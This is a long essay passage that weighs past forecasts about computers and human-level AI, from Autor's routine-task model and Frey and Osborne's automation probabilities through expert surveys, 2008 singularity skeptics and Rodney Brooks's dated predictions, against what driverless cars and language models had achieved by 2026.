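A short formula turned this classification into a forecast:

output = (routine labour + computers)^(1 − β) × (non-routine labour)^β, with β between 0 and 1.

The formula adds computers to routine labour because either can do routine work. It multiplies the result by non-routine labour because each kind of work is more useful when there is more of the other. If β is ½ and cheap computers quadruple the amount of routine work done, an extra hour of non-routine work becomes twice as valuable. So as computers get cheaper, employers should want fewer record-keepers and more managers.

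This described the recent past well. Autor and colleagues scored the tasks in American jobs on a scale with the 1960 average set at 50. By 1998 the score for non-routine interactive work had risen to 62, and that for routine mental work had fallen to 44. The shifts were largest in the industries that were computerising fastest.

The paper was cautious in its predictions. Autor and colleagues said that non-routine mental tasks "do not (yet) lend themselves to computerization" and that the need for explicit instructions was a constraint "at present". They added in a footnote that pattern-recognition software such as neural networks was under development but had so far played little part in the spread of computers.

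### The left turn against oncoming traffic

Levy and Murnane were less guarded in their book *The New Division of Labor* (2004). Its best-known passage, which Frey and Osborne quote in *The Future of Employment* (2013), is about turning left against oncoming traffic. Levy and Murnane thought a driver had so much to take into account that it was "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would reproduce what the driver does.

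Where people drive on the right, a left turn crosses the path of oncoming cars. Popular Science's *Left turns are hard for self-driving cars and people alike* calls it one of the hardest manoeuvres for any driver when there is no green arrow to give the turning car priority. An obvious rule is to go if the gap in the traffic lasts longer than the turn. If the turn takes five seconds, the nearest oncoming car must be more than about 70 metres away if it is travelling at 50 km/h, and more than about 110 metres away at 80 km/h, so the rule has to account for speed.

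It also needs exceptions, because the approaching car may be slowing down to turn, a van may be hiding a cyclist, or somebody may be crossing the side street. The US Federal Highway Administration analysed just one version, a left turn on a yellow light. It divided the turn into five stages and kept the analysis manageable by assuming, among other things, that the driver knew the junction, had another car close behind and did not need to change lanes. Just 20 conditions that can each be true or false produce more than a million combinations.

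The conditions themselves are even harder to program. A camera supplies millions of brightness values, and nobody can say which patterns represent a pedestrian about to step off the kerb. According to a summary on the blog Farnam Street, Levy and Murnane thought that programmers would have the most trouble with human perception, pattern recognition and conceptual knowledge.

A newspaper later reported that the book had called driverless cars impossible, and Levy was unhappy at being singled out. In the passage, Levy and Murnane claimed only that a particular method was hard to imagine. But they used this claim to show which work would remain for people, which required the stronger claim that no other method would work either.

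### From desert races to city streets

In March 2004 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best entrant stopped after about seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course, and Stanford University's came first. In November 2007 DARPA held a third race, among other cars on the streets of a disused air base. In one qualifying test, the vehicles had to turn left across a stream of cars driven by professionals. Six vehicles finished, and Carnegie Mellon University's won.

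The economist Daniel Susskind argues that economists who sort jobs by task have often underestimated machines, and points out that a type of driverless car appeared only two years after the 2003 paper. But the 2005 cars drove along desert tracks with no oncoming traffic, whereas Autor and colleagues had written about driving in cities. The 2007 race is better evidence against their view, although it took place on a closed course.

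In October 2010 Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. The cars had already covered many miles of public road, with a trained person behind the wheel to take over when necessary, which showed that a computer could usually cope with traffic. In October 2020 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix. That is a reasonable date to say that events had overtaken the forecast about driving.

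The left turn proved as difficult as Levy and Murnane had supposed. *Waymo's left turns frustrate other drivers* describes how the company's early test vans hesitated at an unprotected left turn near its office in Chandler, Arizona. Several neighbours said they hated the vans.

### Why the inference failed

A car doesn't have to turn left across oncoming traffic the way a person does, although Levy and Murnane asked for rules that would replicate a driver's behaviour. The car that won the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge decided when to go largely by rules that its programmers had written. Its lasers and radar measured the distance and speed of other cars, so it could calculate the gap with simple arithmetic. Human drivers judge the gap by eye and could not have given a programmer those numbers. Autor and colleagues had warned in 2003 against assuming that a machine must reproduce everything a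 worker does. They noted that cash machines had taken over much of a bank teller's work without making polite conversation.

Engineers turned to machine learning to predict what a pedestrian is about to do, which lasers can't detect. They record a car's sensor data as it drives, including where each pedestrian, cyclist and car is at a given moment. A neural network learns from these recordings to predict where each of them will be a few seconds later. The recordings also show where each one actually went, so nobody has to explain how people can tell that a pedestrian is about to cross.

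The economists argued that if nobody can state the rules for a task, nobody can program a computer to do it. This doesn't follow, because a computer can learn from examples. Polanyi's remark doesn't support the inference either. He said that theory cannot replace a driver's skill, which people get by practising. A trained network is similar, since its engineers can't read a rule for pedestrians off its weights. Levy and Murnane were right that hand-written rules would not be enough for recognising and anticipating other road users, but wrong to conclude that computers could not do it. Hand-written rules did better than they expected at timing the turn.

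Autor revised the argument in essays of 2014 and 2015, where he named the difficulty "Polanyi's paradox" and described two ways around it. Engineers can simplify the machine's surroundings, a point the 2003 paper had already made about factories. For example, they can give a car a detailed map of every kerb and traffic light before it sets out. They can also let a machine learn from examples. Autor thought, reasonably for 2015, that machine learning still gave uneven results, but he no longer treated unstated rules as a fixed barrier.

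Tacit skills are still hard to automate where examples are scarce or mistakes can do serious harm. If a hazard occurs once in ten million miles, a fleet that drives 50 million miles will meet it about five times. That gives a network very little to learn from, and any of the five encounters could injure someone. Developers can simulate more cases or program the car to stop when it is unsure, but a stopped car can also be a hazard. Cleaning a stranger's house is less dangerous than driving, but no one has recorded what cleaners' hands feel and do on a scale comparable to the text on the internet or the logs of a fleet of cars.

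### Frey and Osborne's new boundary

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, both at the University of Oxford, reclassified driving as a task that computers could do. They argued that large collections of data were turning many non-routine tasks into well-defined problems, and that computers would "soon" take over truck driving and legal writing.

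They then named three bottlenecks that would probably protect occupations from automation for another decade or two: perception and manipulation in cluttered places, creative intelligence, and social intelligence, which includes persuasion and care. To estimate the risk to each occupation, they and a group of machine-learning researchers first labeled 70 occupations by hand as fully automatable or not. A statistical model then used those labels and government data on the skills each occupation requires to estimate the probability of automation for all 702 occupations in the study. The occupations they rated as high risk accounted for about 47% of American employment.

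| Occupation | Estimated probability of automation, 2013 | What machines could do by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 89% | Drive passengers in parts of some cities |
| Heavy truck drivers | 79% | Haul freight on a few routes |
| Computer programmers | 48% | Write and test much ordinary code |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | Outrank professional translations in many language pairs |
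| Mathematicians | 5% | Prove famous conjectures, with people choosing the problems |
| Developers of software applications | 4% | Write and test much ordinary code |
| Writers and authors | 4% | Write short passages that trained readers like |

These probabilities are less objective than they look. Taxi driving was among the 70 occupations that the group labelled by hand, and they marked it as automatable, so its 89% partly reflects their opinion. Frey and Osborne's text is also inconsistent with their figures. They wrote that large databases of code might eventually let algorithms learn to write programs from a description and improve on human programmers. That was a good forecast, but their method ranked application developers among the workers in the country safest from automation.

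Frey and Osborne considered creative work hard to automate because people cannot state their creative values "sufficiently clearly that they can be encoded in an program". On social intelligence, they said that somebody would have to provide algorithms with common-sense information that people find difficult to articulate. Both arguments rely on Polanyi's paradox, which they had set aside for driving. Language models later got around it in writing and conversation in the same way, by learning from what people had written.

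Persuasion was their example of work that would not soon be automated. In an experiment published by Francesco Salvi and colleagues in 2025, people debated online with either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. These were short written debates with strangers, and a salesperson or nurse must do much more. Perception and manipulation has been the most lasting bottleneck. Frey and Osborne expected homes to be harder for robots than warehouses or hospitals, because homes are cluttered and not designed for wheeled machines, and so far they have been right.

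### Driverless taxis and trucks

Driverless taxis arrived later than several companies had promised, but they are now an ordinary business in some places. In February 2026 Waymo said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, including Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. In October 2025 Baidu reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week in China. Waymo did not offer the public rides on freeways until November 2025. Freeways have no left turns across traffic, but mistakes at high speed are more dangerous, and a car can't safely stop in its lane when its software can't interpret a situation.

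Waymo's own researchers made the most detailed comparison with human drivers. By January 2025, the company's cars had driven 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared the cars' crash rate over those miles with a human rate from police records in the same cities, adjusted for unreported crashes and for the streets where Waymo drives most. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where left turns happen.

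The insurer Swiss Re provided a partial check by comparing liability claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles with claims against human drivers. Bodily injury claims were 92% lower for Waymo. Claims come from people outside the company who have good reason to file them, but Waymo employees helped write that study too. Neither study covers enough driving to compare deaths. The United States has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so average human drivers would be expected to have less than one fatal crash in 56.7 million miles.

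People still help the cars from a distance. Waymo says its remote staff don't steer but give guidance when a car requests it. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many cars requested confirmation at once before crossing junctions with dead traffic lights. Responses were slow, and cars stood still in the street. The same month, Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. An earlier competitor, Cruise, lost its California permit to operate without drivers in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service the next year.

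Trucks are further behind. In May 2025 the company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the cab. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request, though not to drive. Frey and Osborne were right that truck driving could be automated but too early in expecting it "soon".

Autor and colleagues wrote about city traffic in general, and driverless services still choose which cities to serve and map them in advance. A prediction that no computer would drive everywhere a competent person can, in any weather, would still hold, but the economists of 2003 and 2004 did not make it.

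### What happened to the jobs

Frey and Osborne's 47% was an estimate of the share of jobs that computers might become able to do, though people often mistake it for a forecast about employment. They said they had not tried to capture everything that affects an employer's decision to automate. A company must also be able to afford the machines, get permission to use them and find someone to do the rest of the job. Truck drivers, for example, also inspect their vehicles, secure loads and deal with customers.

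Driverless vehicles have had little visible effect on the number of truck drivers so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.6 million heavy truck drivers in 2013 and about 2.1 million in 2024. Anyone who took the 79% as a prediction of job losses within a decade was wrong. The number of drivers can also fall for reasons unrelated to automation. Autor and colleagues' score for non-routine manual work fell from 50 in 1960 to 41 in 1998, and it fell fastest in the 1960s, before computers were common in workplaces.

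Writing and programming are the harder test of the 2003 forecast that computers would make workers in such jobs more valuable. The formula implies this only as long as computers cannot do the non-routine work themselves. Once they can, they must be added to non-routine labour in the formula as well, and they may compete with a writer instead of raising the value of her time.

There is some evidence of such competition. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied freelancers on the website Upwork and found that writers' monthly earnings fell by about 5% after ChatGPT appeared. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported from American payroll records that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers held steady or grew. Interest rates rose and technology companies cut their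 hiring during the same period, so AI may not account for the whole decline. The difference between age groups may mean that AI replaces what developers learn in college sooner than what they learn on the job, much of which nobody has written down.

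## Predictions that human-level AI was centuries away or would never come, 2006 to 2016

Frey and Osborne estimated the risk to individual occupations, while other forecasters considered human-level AI as a whole. Many of these forecasters were answering people who expected a "singularity", when machines would surpass human intelligence and keep improving themselves. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", according to Popular Science's *The End Is A.I*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level machines by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, because he thought technology improved exponentially and would bring "20,000 years of progress" this century, a phrase quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025).

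### The poll at Dartmouth

In July 2006 Dartmouth College held AI@50, a conference marking fifty years since the summer workshop there that gave the field its name. One of its aims was to project where AI was going (Moor 2006, *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*). The audience included every living participant in the 1956 workshop, a group of graduate students with DARPA funding, and a few theorists. They answered multiple-choice questions with wireless voting devices. The organisers did not publish the results, but *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) includes a selection.

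One question was when machines would first be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Another was when people would understand the architecture of the brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought.

| Answer | Machines simulate every aspect of intelligence | People understand the brain's architecture well enough |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 (5%) | 12 (11%) |
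| 11 to 25 years | 3 (2%) | 15 (14%) |
| 26 to 50 years | 14 (11%) | 24 (22%) |
| More than 50 years | 50 (41%) | 44 (40%) |
| Never | 50 (41%) | 15 (14%) |
| Total | 123 | 110 |

Of the 123 people surveyed, 100 expected human-level AI to take more than 50 years or never arrive. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* cites a warning by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser that many of them were probably students rather than experts, and that some may have thought the question covered machine consciousness.

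The second column gives some support to Muehlhauser's suspicion about consciousness. If the 110 people who answered the question about the brain were all among the 123, then at least 37 of the 50 who said "never" about intelligence also answered that question, and at most 15 of them said "never" again. So at least 22 people expected us to understand the brain well enough to simulate human thought, but denied that machines would ever simulate every aspect of intelligence. They may have believed that any simulation would lack something, such as consciousness, or they may have answered carelessly.

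Müller and Bostrom tried to avoid this confusion in their 2012 and 2013 survey by asking when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Of the 549 people they approached, 170 replied. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of such a machine by 2040, and among highly cited AI researchers the median was 2050. Only 4% said the chance would never reach 50%. The two surveys reached different people, but the wording probably explains much of the difference in their results, since a machine could do most jobs without having every aspect of human intelligence.

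### Etzioni's survey and the argument about it

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, doubted that Müller and Bostrom had surveyed the right people. Some of their respondents came from conferences on building human-level AI, whose participants might be expected to think it was near. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, whom it elects for sustained contributions to the field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* describes the survey in detail.

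The survey's only question was when we would achieve superintelligence, defined in Bostrom's words as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Of the 80 Fellows who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never". Etzioni reported the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, with the headline that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

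In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected that Etzioni had not asked the Fellows whether AI was a threat. He had inferred that they were unconcerned from the dates they predicted for superintelligence, calling 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had himself answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. The two added that the answers agreed with Bostrom's data, in which more than half the respondents had put even human-level AI more than 25 years away. They said the headline could as easily have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

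In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said that all three wanted to use data to assess the risk, and that "time will tell" on their remaining differences.

Dafoe and Russell were right that the survey did not justify the headline, but their own alternative was no better, because a Fellow who had to choose among four answers and picked "more than 25 years" might have thought superintelligence likely but not inevitable. The bigger weakness is that this answer covered every date from 2041 onwards, so Fellows who expected superintelligence in 2045 had to give the same reply as those who expected it in 2500. We can already grade one of the survey's forecasts. All 80 Fellows ruled out superintelligence within ten years, and in March 2026 no machine was better than the best people in practically every field.

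### What the technologists said in 2008

Polls record dates but not reasons. For reasons, the best collection is the June 2008 issue of *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, which published a special report on the singularity. Its editors say in IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture* that most of the authors they invited had not publicly taken a side. The report, *The Singularity*, by Zorpette, Horgan and others (2008), also printed short statements from well-known technologists and scientists. Several were sympathetic to the idea, but these five were not:

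| Who | Forecast | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist | Doubtful "in the next couple of centuries" | Life and intelligence are far more complex than believers in the singularity suppose |
| Gordon Moore, co-founder of Intel | Unlikely, "at least for a long time" | He did not know why he felt this way, but he pointed out that people also have hands and bodies, and did not see how machines would close that gap |
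| Steven Pinker, psychologist | "Not the slightest reason to believe" in it | People can imagine things that never arrive, such as domed cities, and processing power does not solve every problem |
| Jeff Hawkins, founder of Palm Computing | Runaway growth in intelligence "will never happen" | Intelligence depends on experience and training, and exponential growth uses up resources |
| T. J. Rodgers, head of a chip company | Does not believe in it | As with extraterrestrial life, "we would have seen it by now" |

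These five people did not all deny the same thing. Hawkins expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, perhaps quickly, and rejected only the idea that the machines would then improve without limit. Moore could imagine machines that were "intellectually more capable than humans" but still clumsy. His doubt has held up better for physical tasks than for intellectual ones, since robots are still far from doing ordinary housework.

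Rodgers's reason is the weakest in the table, because it would also have ruled out aeroplanes in 1902, when nobody had seen one. Pinker fairly objected to treating a vivid picture of the future as evidence for it, but his objection doesn't show that the picture is false. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), published in the same issue, the philosopher Nordmann objected to the believers' habit of extending exponential trends into the future. Vinge conceded that anyone who uses trends for outright forecasts is asking for embarrassment, but still said he would be surprised if the singularity had not happened by 2030. The roboticist Rodney Brooks strongly suspected that truly intelligent machines would not come before then.

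When the magazine returned to the subject in 2017, experts were no closer to agreement. Crowder (2017) reports that one expected computers to match the brain by 2029 and another thought it might take "many hundred years".

### Horgan on the missing theory of the brain

The most detailed skeptical argument in the 2008 issue came from John Horgan, a science journalist. Believers in the singularity had estimated the brain's computing power at 10 quadrillion operations a second by multiplying a quadrillion synapses, the connections between neurons, by an average of 10 signals a second. Supercomputers were on course to exceed that within a decade, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. Horgan did not dispute the trend, but argued that such a machine would still need the brain's software, and nobody knew what that was.

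Neuroscientists disagreed about how neurons encode information. Some thought the code was in how often a neuron fires, others in the exact timing of its signals. Gerald Edelman proposed that groups of neurons compete to match sensory input, while Wolf Singer emphasised groups that fire in synchrony. Christof Koch told Horgan that there might be no universal principle. The neurobiologist Steven Rose thought the hardware estimate was wrong too, because the brain may also compute through genes and hormones, which would make its capacity many orders of magnitude greater. Eric Kandel, a Nobel laureate, said that "no one has the foggiest notion" how a brain makes a conscious mind.

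Horgan was right about the state of neuroscience, which has since advanced less than some neuroscientists hoped. In 1998 Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years, and in 2023 he conceded the bet. Horgan's argument works well against the prospect that most interested him, copying a person's mind into a computer, but it works against AI in general only if the software has to come from the brain.

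### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft and founder of Etzioni's institute, made that further claim with the computer scientist Mark Greaves in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. Their article, "The Singularity Isn't Near", was a direct reply to Kurzweil's date of 2045. The argument had four steps:

1. Faster hardware is not enough. Running the software of 2011 more quickly would not make it intelligent, so someone has to write better software.
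2. Software with human-level intelligence requires a scientific understanding of human cognition. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists two alternatives that they considered, duplicating a brain and creating something equivalent from scratch, but they did not expect either by 2045.
3. Such understanding gets harder to gain as it deepens. Scientists who study a natural system in more detail need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake. In a passage that *The Complexity Brake* reproduces, they say that evolution shaped every structure in the brain for a particular purpose, whereas a computer has billions of identical transistors. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their conclusion that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more".
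4. Kurzweil's date would therefore need a "massive acceleration" of research on every part of the brain, just where progress should be slowing. They thought the singularity would be "a very long time coming", in the words that *Existential risk from AI* preserves.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine later that month. He disputed the first step by arguing that software improves too, sometimes faster than hardware. His example was a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000. He disputed the complexity brake by arguing that the brain cannot be as complicated as Allen and Greaves thought, because its design must fit in the genome, which he estimated at about 50 million bytes once compressed. He concluded that the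 brain must repeat a modest number of patterns many times.

Neither point is decisive. One planning problem is weak evidence about software in general, and a short design can still be hard to understand. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody has worked out whether White can force a win. Kurzweil also accepted more of the second step than he needed to, since he expected research on the brain to supply many of the methods for AI.

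Cannon (2011) rejected that step in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that people can simulate a system without understanding it if they can scan it in enough detail.

### How people built the systems of the 2020s

Allen and Greaves were right that running the software of 2011 faster would not have made it intelligent. But they treated hardware and software as separate problems, and with neural networks, better hardware can lead to better software. More computing power lets developers train a larger network on more examples, which produces a better program. In 2012, a year after their article, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used two graphics cards made for video games to train a network that recognised objects in photographs. It put the right label among its five best guesses about 85% of the time, against 74% for the nearest competitor.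 Its basic design dated from the 1980s. Later progress also depended on better designs, including the one behind LLMs.

The second step has held up worst, because developers trained LLMs to respond to sentences without first working out how people understand them. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, the shift to neural networks was a profound break with earlier approaches. Developers did borrow a little from biology, taking the idea of simple connected units from neurons and drawing on studies of vision in cats for networks that process images. But the procedure that adjusts the weights comes from calculus, and nobody has shown that the brain learns in the same way.

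Most experts did not foresee this either. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents which research approaches might contribute most to machines that could do most jobs, and allowed several answers. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 48%. Neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large data sets 36%, yet these three together describe fairly well what developers went on to use.

*The Singularity, AI and IEEE* (2008), a blog post about the *Spectrum* issue, drew on a book by Eric Baum, who argued that evolution had compressed a huge amount of information into the brain and that AI would somehow have to replicate this. The blogger was confident that the singularity would not happen in his lifetime. He did not consider the shortcut that LLMs later took of learning from text written by people whose brains evolution had already shaped.

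The third step, that the brain gets harder to understand as we learn more, may well be true. But it matters less if people can build capable systems without understanding them, as they have with LLMs.

None of this strictly refutes Allen and Greaves. They claimed that human-level AI requires a science of cognition, so only a human-level machine built without one would be a counterexample. A defender can still say that whatever today's systems lack requires such a science, but this becomes less plausible the longer machines keep gaining abilities without it. The premise was still common in 2016. In April that year, a month after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an article argued that computers had no good model of human intelligence to simulate. Hot Air's *When is the Singularity?* (2016) reproduces part of the article, and *The Field Of Artificial Intelligence Has A Long History Of Over-Promising*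 identifies it as a *New York Times* piece by John Markoff, a technology reporter.

### What can be graded so far

| Statement | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No superintelligence within ten years (all 80 of Etzioni's respondents, 2016) | Gradable: standing, for good |
| The motivation to build human-level AI will probably never come (Pinker, 2015) | Gradable: overtaken |
| There is no reason to believe in a singularity (Pinker, 2008) | No date or test |
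| It is unlikely "at least for a long time" (Moore, 2008) | No date or test |
| No superintelligence for more than 25 years (54 of Etzioni's respondents, 2016) | Open until March 2041 |
| No singularity by 2045 (Allen and Greaves, 2011) | Open until 2045 |
| Machines will not simulate every aspect of intelligence for 50 years (50 people at AI@50, 2006) | Open until 2056, unless "every aspect" includes consciousness |
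| No singularity for a couple of centuries (Hofstadter, 2008) | Open until about 2200 |
| No runaway growth in machine intelligence, ever (Hawkins, 2008) | Open |

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), Pinker accepted that a machine could in principle match and exceed the human mind. But he thought we would "probably never see the sustained technological and economic motivation" to build one, because an AI system can be profitable without duplicating a person, just as a car does not have to duplicate a horse. He assumed that the profitable systems would be specialised ones, for driving a car or predicting an epidemic. OpenAI was founded in December 2015 and later defined its goal as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It and its competitors have raised enormous sums to pursue that goal, and companies have found that they can sell one general model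 for thousands of different tasks.

Some forecasts were so hedged that no outcome could count against them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, for example, wrote in *The Singularity Is Far* that superintelligent AI within a century was possible but "not quite so likely as commonly supposed". That may have been sensible advice to enthusiasts.

The open forecasts may be hard to judge even when their dates arrive. In August 2026 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* that researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition. People could also argue at length about which fields count toward superintelligence "in practically every field".

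### Who changed their minds

Allen died in 2018. Moore died in March 2023, and his obituary on Future Timeline (2023) repeated his 2008 doubts. Hofstadter changed his mind most clearly. In a 2023 podcast interview, he said he used to think it would be hundreds of years before a machine came anywhere near the human mind. "I never imagined that computers would rival, let alone surpass, human intelligence," he said. He now thought they might surpass it very soon. When the interviewer asked what he meant by "soon", he said that part of him thought five years, part of him thought 20, and part of him had no idea.

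His reasons were that computers had done things he had not expected: beating Kasparov and the best go players, translating, answering difficult questions and writing poetry. He would also never have believed that deep thinking could come out of a network like an LLM, in which signals pass in one direction only. His confidence had begun to weaken long before ChatGPT. About nine years earlier, he had told a meeting of Google researchers that their work terrified him, though he energetically criticised early LLMs in between.

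Hofstadter's change of mind is good evidence that events had contradicted his 2008 expectations. It is much weaker evidence about when human-level AI will arrive, because he offered no calculation for either his two-century estimate or his five-year one.

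## Rodney Brooks's dated predictions and other public wagers, 2018 to 2026

Most of the forecasters who put human-level AI centuries away named no earlier event that would show whether they were on the right track. On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018). It gave dates for dozens of events in self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight. He promised to review the list every New Year's Day until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. Brooks observed that people underestimate how long the world takes to adopt a technology after the first demonstrations. He wanted to temper expectations, such as the belief that truck drivers were about to lose their jobs.

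### How the scorecard works

Each forecast has at least one of three labels. "No earlier than" a year means the event will not happen before that year, "by" a year means it will have happened by then, and "not in my lifetime" means it will not happen before 2050. Some events have both an earliest and a latest date.

In his yearly reviews, Brooks colours each date once he thinks he can judge it. Green means he was right, red that he was too pessimistic and blue that he was too optimistic (Brooks 2020, *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*). In January 2025 he added a category, "hemming and hawing", for things that look like the event he predicted but differ from what companies had promised, usually because people out of sight are helping the machine (Brooks 2025).

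Brooks based his dates on his experience of how slowly technologies spread. In his August 2026 essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he writes that a research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, that even software typically takes twenty years or more to spread, and that a technology needs over fifty years of large-scale use to reshape the economy. Hype spreads much faster, he adds, and people confuse its speed with the others. Self-driving cars fit this pattern well. Brooks heard a talk in 1987 about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich, and in 2026 Waymo had a licence for only about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. The pattern fits ChatGPT badly, since hundreds of millions of people were using it within three years of its release.

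These are his main forecasts about AI, robots and driving, with what he had said about each by July 2026.

| Forecast | Date | Brooks's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Right: it was LLMs, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context and doesn't fall into repeated patterns | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023, in use in 2025 | Too optimistic |
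| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Right, settled early |
| A driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points in a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo's service looks like this, but people help the cars |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | No demonstration yet, so the products may come later still |
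| A robot that takes a parcel from a vehicle into a house | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2025, in use no earlier than 2028 | Right, settled early |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | Right, settled early |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Between 2030 and 2040 | Open, with very slow progress |
| An AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 | Open |
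| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |
| A robot that understands people as a six-year-old does, or has any real idea of its own existence | Not in his lifetime | Open |

### The 2026 scorecard

Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concluded that his forecasts had held up well but had been a little too optimistic. He also described nearly making the mistake of predicting when bitcoin would fall to $200. Its price on the last day of 2017 was around $13,000, which seemed insane to him, but he left the forecast out because he had no expertise in the subject.

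Brooks answered "no and yes" to the question of whether he had seen LLMs coming. In 2018 he had predicted that the next big thing would arrive no earlier than 2023 and would build on papers already in print. The paper that introduced the main design behind LLMs had come out in June 2017. But he did not foresee that the next big thing would be language models, and he admits he was lucky with the year. As late as January 2023, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, he thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules.

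Brooks deserves less credit for this forecast than he takes. He predicted something beyond deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, but LLMs are such networks. His 2018 list also predicted that by 2020 the popular press would be reporting that the era of deep learning was over. Read strictly, the forecast has not come true, because nothing has yet replaced deep learning, though he has until the end of 2027 to be proved right. It is correct if it means only that something important would grow out of existing work, but that is a weak prediction because most important developments do.

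Brooks graded his forecast about the conversational agent more strictly. He said chatbots still needed some form of memory for past events, and probably continuous updating, before they could follow the flow of a person's life. A more generous judge might have counted the forecast as correct, because chatbots could by then store notes about a user between conversations.

### Seven forecasts settled early

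In late July 2026 Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, gave early verdicts on seven forecasts dated 2026 to 2028. Two were about spaceflight. The other five were all "no earlier than" forecasts, and he marked them all as right:

- **Taxis in 50 cities.** Waymo served five major cities in 2025, and Brooks expected it to reach ten in 2026. It would then have to expand fivefold in 2027.
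- **Care of the elderly.** He knew of no robot that could reliably do even one of the jobs, such as helping a person out of bed.
- **Parcels.** He had seen no plausible demonstration. Robots that deliver food still need somebody to load them, a customer to unload them and a remote operator in case of trouble.
- **Electric cars.** They made up less than 8.5% of US car sales in 2025, far below the 30% that he had said would not come before 2027.
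- **Human drivers.** No city had banned them from a large area to make room for driverless cars, which he had also dated no earlier than 2027.

A forecast that something won't happen before 2028 can be proved wrong until the last day of 2027, so the verdicts on taxis, care and parcels are themselves forecasts, though they look very safe. After these verdicts, Brooks counted 19 forecasts still open. Those about driving all have dates of 2035 or later, except for one 2031 deadline for the ban on human drivers.

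### New forecasts to 2036, and a date for human-level AI

Brooks made a second set of forecasts in March 2025. Brooks, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, covers the period to 1 January 2036. One of the five is about quantum computers, and the others are about AI and robots:

- Only Waymo and Zoox, which Amazon owns, will determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States. How often people have to intervene will decide whether the cars make money.
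- The hands of robots in use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands, and walking humanoid robots will be too unsafe to stand near unless somebody invents new mechanical systems.
- Researchers will try artificial neurons very different from today's, whose design dates from 1960, but no clear winner will emerge.
- The LLMs worth using will be those that can explain which data led to which output, with a lot of other machinery around them to keep them under control.

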